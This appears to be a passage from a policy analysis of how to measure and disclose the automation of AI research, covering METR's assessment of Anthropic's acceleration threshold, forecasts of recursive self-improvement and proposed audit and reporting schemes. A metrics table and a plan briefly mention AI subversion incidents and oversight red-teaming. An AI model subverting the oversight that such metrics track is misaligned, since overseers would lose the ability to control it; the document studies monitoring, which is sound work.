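According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate was about two times. The gap is smaller if Greenblatt meant the speed-up due to AI alone, since METR guessed that AI supplied 80% of the increase. On that assumption, a doubled pace means that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which is still well above Greenblatt's range. But if the pace was 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI's effect would be about 1.23 times, which is within Greenblatt's range.

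His forecast was reasonable given the public evidence. With equal weights on labour and compute, 1.15 to 1.3 times corresponds to a labour uplift of 1.7 to 2.6, a range that includes Kwa's estimate from code of about 2.5. METR's central figures require an uplift of about five. Either staff were getting far more from AI than the code figures suggested, the simple model linking labour to progress was wrong, or METR's estimate of the pace was too high.

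Other forecasters also expected slower progress. Mowshowitz puts the measured acceleration several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research is automated quickly. He was not surprised, and points out that six weeks earlier the Opus 5.5 system card had already given a figure of at least 1.5. A later card, for a Haiku model, gave about 1.7. Anthropic's private estimate had been just below two since August, so the rise in the published figures partly reflected what the company chose to include. Someone who followed only those figures might have concluded that the speed-up was growing by the week.

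### Whether it was a false alarm

Cotra concludes that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by early November. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. She argues that the current pace is about double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and that the increase is mostly because of AI. She also notes that her rough estimate of a tenfold labour uplift is close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported informally.

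But the policy also compares the current pace with what Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI, and this comparison is harder to satisfy. Let *G* be the current pace relative to the old one, and *q* the share of the increase due to AI. Progress is then

*G* / (1 + (1 − *q*)(*G* − 1))

times as fast as it would be without AI. With *q* at 0.8, the ratio reaches two only when *G* is about 2.7. METR's central estimate meets Cotra's test but not this one. If AI caused half of the acceleration or less, as Tadepalli argues, the ratio could never reach two, however fast overall progress became. Taken literally, then, METR's best guesses imply that Anthropic had not yet observed a doubling in October.

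The measured pace could be wrong too. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, or if Mythos Preview was partly a one-off jump, the real ratio could be about 1.5. Salvaggio argues that recent gains depend on checkable answers, so progress on open-ended work may not have sped up as much. In that case, a doubling on the well-specified tasks that METR's estimate covers would not meet Anthropic's threshold, which refers to overall capabilities.

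Mowshowitz instead thinks the public evidence is only the part of the case that METR could publish, and that the redacted material makes the case stronger. That could well be true, though even METR found much of the redacted evidence ambiguous.

The announcement of 10 November can't yet be graded as a correct or false alarm, because Anthropic gave no period for its forecast. An outside analyst could choose one now, such as a year. Anthropic's best models would then have to gain at least 30 points by November 2027, double the old pace of 15 points a year. They would have to gain 40 if the comparison is with progress without AI and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase in pace. If they gained only 20, the announcement would have been a false alarm.

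### What the threshold itself warns of

Anthropic regards the threshold as "a potential early warning" of a much larger event. In the August report, it described the most serious possibility as a thousandfold to ten-billionfold scale-up within a year, as automated research compounds. METR could therefore find it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold and still agree that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

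The threshold is closer than those numbers suggest. If the scale-up refers to effective compute, and an ordinary year brings ninefold growth as in Anthropic's example, growing a thousandfold in a year would require a pace about 3.1 times the old one, and growing ten-billionfold would require about 10.5 times. METR would not have been surprised by a current pace three times the old one. If the pace is now double the old one and doubles again over the next year, it would reach 3.1 times after about eight months.

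Cotra and Mowshowitz make naive extrapolations of this kind. Cotra predicts superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz predicts full recursive self-improvement in less than a year, though he allows that bottlenecks could appear or the estimates could be wrong. Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, which Mowshowitz quotes, is a little slower. It has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and research plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. All three extend a recent trend of about a year, and none has a record showing how often such trends continue.

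### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic had planned to complete four measures by the time its models reached the threshold. It would do ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers. It would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from people and models. It would systematically test its models' alignment, including by examining their internal workings. Its own testers would become better at getting past its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined.

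Mowshowitz judged in August that Anthropic had made only marginal progress and was not close to finishing. Anthropic declared the threshold met 88 days after it published the report. It could argue that the deadline had not arrived because no current model had reached the threshold. In that case, declaring the threshold met early, based on a forecast, gave it some extra time. The company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more reports.

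Anthropic continued development. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) had reported in August that the company would keep Model 2 internal but was not slowing down broadly. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as making clear that Anthropic would not do so alone, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its research. Anthropic's policy also includes stricter recommendations for the industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following by itself. A week after the announcement, the company filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and continued with the share sale.

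Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He defended the redactions, saying the material was commercially sensitive, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full evidence.

In August, Mowshowitz had predicted that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. Anthropic did neither in November. But its declaration committed it to little beyond measures it was already planning, so a false alarm would have had almost no consequences for the company. The declaration would have been stronger evidence of what Anthropic expected if it had also required a pause.

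## Getting the data and keeping it honest

Most signals of AI research automation come from a handful of companies, each with an interest in how its figures look. Anthropic, for example, measured its progress against a threshold it wrote itself. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, that details of the technology and its risks have come mainly from AI companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves. By contrast, the NBER's committee dates recessions from figures that public agencies compile from thousands of firms, none of which can do much to change the total.

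### Fourteen metrics

In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen metrics in four groups. They rated how feasible each would be to collect and how sensitive it would be to share.

| Group | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | AI performance on research tests | High | Low |
| Experimental | AI compared with people and with mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
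| Experimental | Oversight red-teaming | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Misalignment evaluations | High | Low to moderate |
| Experimental | Fall in compute needed for a fixed score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Survey | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Survey | AI use in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Operational | Researchers' use of time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
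| Operational | Oversight effectiveness retrospectives | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Operational | AI subversion incidents | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | Researcher headcount and performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Organisational | Distribution of compute | Moderate to high | High |
| Organisational | Capital share | High | Moderate |
| Organisational | AI permission lists | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

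Companies already sometimes publish the two highest-rated metrics, test scores and staff surveys. Several of the others measure oversight more than automation. Chan and colleagues want to know the size of the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

They ask companies to track how much of their own research AI does, how this affects oversight, and whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research. Governments should set up confidential reporting, starting with high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of compute and the capital share. Third parties, such as non-profit research groups, can estimate headcount and compute from public sources and design surveys and time-tracking software for companies to use.

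Chan and colleagues concede that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, since they measure automation that has already happened. They also warn that the last step to full automation could be hard to see. If AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to a factor of 20. Automating the last 5% would remove that limit, but the automated share would rise by only five percentage points.

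AISI's primer of 30 November 2026 treats evidence about automation as something both governments and the public need. To check whether research is outpacing work on safeguards, a government would have to know the speed of both. AISI also points out that the more of the work AI does, the more each generation of models shapes the next. That is a reason to ask what share of the work AI does and how closely people supervise it. The metrics on time, decisions and permissions would partly reveal both. But AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) disclaims any wish to mandate requirements, and proposes working with developers on practices that might later become formal standards.

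### What laboratories have to disclose

The main rules on frontier AI require little of this information. Chan and colleagues note that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A company can meet that requirement by describing its approach, without giving any figures on how much research its models do. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of the compute used to train certain models, but training one model uses only part of a laboratory's compute.

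Toner and colleagues concluded that SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI do little to make automation visible. They add that the AI Act may not reach models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. SB 53 may help more through its whistleblower protections. Most older protections cover people who report illegal conduct, and automating a laboratory's research is legal.

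The White House said on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month under a voluntary accord. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. It is too early to know whether the auditors will examine any figures on automation.

Securities law has more force because investors can sue a company that misleads them, but it covers only what matters to investors. Anthropic's prospectus didn't state how much inference it ran internally or how much acceleration it expected. A company that hasn't sold shares to the public doesn't have to file a prospectus, and Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, combines DeepMind's costs with its own.

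None of these rules clearly requires regular figures on researchers' time, internal inference, the capital share or the decisions that AI makes. Companies have voluntarily published more than the rules require. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how the company allocates compute. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that the share of work AI led at Anthropic rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. The same paper notes that OpenAI has published comparable figures, including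 how quickly it runs experiments and how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths.

These are some of the best data available, but either company could stop publishing them at any time. A legal duty to publish would prevent that. However, some participants in Toner and colleagues' workshop who had worked in government said that AI companies were quite willing to share information informally, and strict requirements could give company lawyers more say over what the companies share. Such requirements could also fix in law a list of measures that soon became outdated. Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers as one option, with detailed figures going to the government and more general ones to the public. In the United States, the government could obtain the detailed figures through existing technical partnerships with companies, or compel companies to provide them under laws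 such as the Defense Production Act. None of this would help with laboratories in countries that refuse to take part, for which Toner and colleagues suggest that governments consider gathering intelligence.

### The argument about rivals

Laboratories object that disclosure would help their competitors. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting much of the evidence in METR's assessment. Chan and colleagues take the concern seriously and rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive, because it reveals a company's resources and how productively it uses them. They also note that many frontier companies stopped disclosing training compute in 2024.

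Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* replies that the concern is manageable because most frontier companies probably already understand the technical measures that apply across the industry. It also points out that companies used to publish far more. OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020, and Google published findings on how training compute and data relate to capabilities in 2022.

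The objection is strongest for methods. A rival could copy Anthropic's training technique if it learned how the models were trained, but it would gain much less from learning how many hours Anthropic's researchers spend checking AI's work. Some results fall in between. If a laboratory disclosed that it had cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of five in a year, competitors would learn that such a gain was possible, which might help them a good deal. But Anthropic has already volunteered a breakdown of its compute, one of the two metrics that Chan and colleagues consider most sensitive, so laboratories may be willing to disclose more than their redactions suggest.

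Delaying publication would protect companies better, but the figures would then come too late to serve as warnings. Confidential reporting is more attractive because the figures can be both detailed and prompt.

### Confidential figures and published totals

Statistical agencies have long experience with this problem. The Census Bureau surveys American manufacturers to measure new orders for durable goods, one of the better indicators in Moore and Shiskin's plan. The Bureau publishes totals, and the law forbids it to release anything that identifies a company's answers.

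A total can still give a company away if only a few firms contribute to it. Suppose five laboratories use 300,000, 250,000, 10,000, 10,000 and 10,000 chips for their internal agents, and an agency publishes the total of 580,000. The second-largest laboratory can subtract its own 250,000 and conclude that the largest uses at most 330,000, which is only 10% too high. Agencies commonly guard against this with a rule that allows a total to appear only if

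(total − largest − second largest) / largest

is above some minimum, such as 15%. Here it is 10%, so the agency would withhold the total. If the five laboratories used 300,000, 250,000, 200,000, 150,000 and 100,000 chips, the ratio would be 150% and the agency could publish. Frontier AI is concentrated enough that some totals would probably fail the test.

Industry totals can also hide a sudden acceleration at one laboratory, which is the event an early warning is meant to catch. If five laboratories had equal internal inference and one doubled while the others stayed flat, the total would rise by 20%, which could pass for ordinary growth. The agency could make the change easier to see by publishing a diffusion index, the share of laboratories whose internal inference per researcher was growing clearly faster than before. A reading of 20% would show that one of the five had accelerated, without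 revealing which one.

The confidentiality rules that work for ordinary statistics fit AI badly. American law lets the Census Bureau use companies' answers only for statistics, so a manufacturer can answer honestly without fear that a regulator will use its figures against it. But an agency that saw signs of runaway automation at one laboratory would want to tell someone who could act. Strict confidentiality would prevent the agency from giving this warning, the most useful one it could offer, while an exception would give laboratories a motive to shade their answers. A compromise would be to write down in advance which readings allow the agency to alert a named official, and to keep everything else confidential, so that laboratories at least know what they are risking.

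### What happens when a figure starts to matter

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when policymakers try to use it for control. For example, the Bank penalised banks for much of the 1970s if their interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by arranging some of their customers' borrowing through bills that other investors held. These bills served much the same purpose as loans funded by deposits but didn't count towards the money supply. When the Bank ended the scheme in 1980, this borrowing returned to banks' books and the measured money supply jumped, although much of the credit already existed.

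Reports of compute use have similar loopholes. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that laboratories report every two weeks how much of their compute goes to capabilities research. They worry most about companies using compute outside the reported total and labelling capabilities work as something else. They note that both can happen without any intent to deceive. If a project improves both safety and capabilities, a manager who wants to keep the reported share down will naturally call it safety research.

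Robert Lucas made a different criticism in 1976. He argued that a relationship measured under one policy may not hold under another, even if every statistic remains accurate, because people adjust to the new policy. The usual example is the trade-off between unemployment and inflation. In the data up to the 1960s, low unemployment tended to go with higher inflation, which suggested that a government could raise employment by accepting more inflation. But workers and firms came to expect the inflation and built it into wages and prices. In 1975 the United States had unemployment above 8% and inflation of about 9%.

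Suppose, for example, that internal inference had usually risen six months before AI progress sped up. If a government then promised to restrict any laboratory whose internal inference doubled, laboratories might give their agents fewer but more valuable jobs and use the remaining chips for experiments. Progress could then accelerate with no rise in internal inference, and the indicator would miss it. Anthropic expects this kind of effect in its own figures, which it says would shift if companies coordinated to slow down.

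Companies can also mislead people by choosing which accurate figures to publish. Toner and colleagues suggest that a company might share information selectively to attract investment, while Chan and colleagues worry that it might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Suppose a company has five independent estimates of its labour uplift, each with a typical error of 20%, and the true figure is 2. The published figure will average about 2.5 if the company always publishes the highest estimate, and about 1.5 if it always publishes the lowest. It could publish the highest before a share sale and the lowest before a regulatory hearing.

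Training on benchmark questions, whether deliberate or accidental, inflates scores and tends to cause false alarms. Changing a definition can delay an alarm by moving the threshold further away. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, quoted by Chan and colleagues, set the threshold at compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By July 2026 the baseline was the fastest sustained pace achieved without significant help from AI. If progress was faster late in the 2018–2024 period than on average, the new threshold is harder to meet. In the hypothetical index used earlier to compare baselines, a similar change delayed the event by eight months. Anthropic gave reasons for its revisions and eventually declared the threshold met, so there is little sign that it was trying to avoid doing so, but outsiders should not have to rely on a company's good faith when it changes a definition.

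The threshold can also seem further away if the company changes how it converts evidence into progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research takes this to mean a gain of about 40 times, and guesses that a labour uplift of about 5 would be enough. With the equal weights on labour and compute used earlier, an uplift of 40 would make algorithms improve about 6.3 times as fast, and an uplift of 5 about 2.2 times. If algorithms supply half of ordinary progress, as in Anthropic's example, overall progress would be about 3.7 times as fast with an uplift of 40 and 1.6 times as fast with an uplift of 5. A company whose staff reported a fourfold gain would therefore be far from the threshold by Anthropic's estimate but close to it by Redwood's.

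### Safeguards and what they cost

Fixing definitions in advance is the easiest protection. The company or agency would publish the formula, the baseline and the conversion before collecting the figures, and would report the old version alongside the new one for at least a year after any change. A poor definition would then last longer. A concrete definition can also measure the wrong thing. A researcher quoted in *Comprehension Audits* complained that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. Reporting both versions limits these problems because the company can correct a mistake without erasing the old series.

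An archive of real-time data would stop anyone from quietly revising past figures. Companies that won't hand over their figures could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them each quarter. This is a short code computed from the file containing the figures, and it changes if anything in the file does. If the company later released the file, anyone could check that it matched the code. The file would need to include some random text, or a rival could guess likely figures and test them against the code. Fingerprints are easy to produce, but they can't show that the original figures were accurate.

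Finding false figures takes auditors. Dean and Larsen would have an outside auditor verify each compute report, which would include descriptions of perhaps 30 projects labelled as having nothing to do with capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a share *m* of that compute is mislabelled, the chance that the sample contains at least one such project is

1 − (1 − *m*)^30.

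A random sample of 30 items has a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled item if 10% of all items are mislabelled, but only a 45% chance if 2% are. An auditor who drew a new sample every two weeks would almost certainly find one within six months, even at the 2% rate, provided they recognised the error.

With additional measures, Dean and Larsen think audits could keep the error to about 6% even if a company was trying hard to cheat. That may be accurate enough to confirm a large shift away from capabilities research, but it is too coarse to measure internal inference. If the error is 6% of all compute, then for a company with Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents it comes to about 71,000 chips, roughly seven times as many as Todd's estimate implies for running 100,000 AI workers. To measure internal inference, auditors would need to examine agents' logs directly. Dean and Larsen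 also want companies to report through a channel with penalties for false statements, which would give liable executives a reason to check the numbers first. Companies would begin with the frameworks they publish under SB 53 and move to financial disclosures.

Auditors need access to people and internal systems, because that is where automation happens. *Comprehension Audits* describes a voluntary standard from 2025 that sets conditions for evaluators' independence and for access to models and data, but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the staff. METR had much of this access at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but an unusual safeguard let METR say that material had been redacted and whether any findings depended significantly on it, so readers could at least judge how much they were taking on trust.

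The independence of auditors is harder to secure. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but Chan and Huamani report that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Salvaggio described METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors. An evaluator that depends on companies for access has some reason to avoid offending them, even if they don't pay it. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would help, but it would help more if someone other than Anthropic chose them. Money is a smaller obstacle. METR's assessment took about two and a half full-time staff, so monitoring five laboratories continuously at that level would take about a dozen people. They would need to understand frontier research, and the laboratories would be trying to hire them too.

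Private tests that change regularly are the best defence against training on benchmarks. An evaluator could replace a quarter of its tasks every three months, publish the retired ones and give each new model both sets. If a model succeeded at 90% of the retired tasks and 75% of the new ones, while models trained before publication did equally well on both, training on the published tasks would be the likely explanation. Replacing a full set of fifty month-long tasks each year would cost about $3 million, based on the earlier estimate. Unreleased models usually run on the laboratory's own computers, so the laboratory could keep a copy of every task. The evaluator would therefore have to retire each task after one use or have an auditor check that none had entered the training data.
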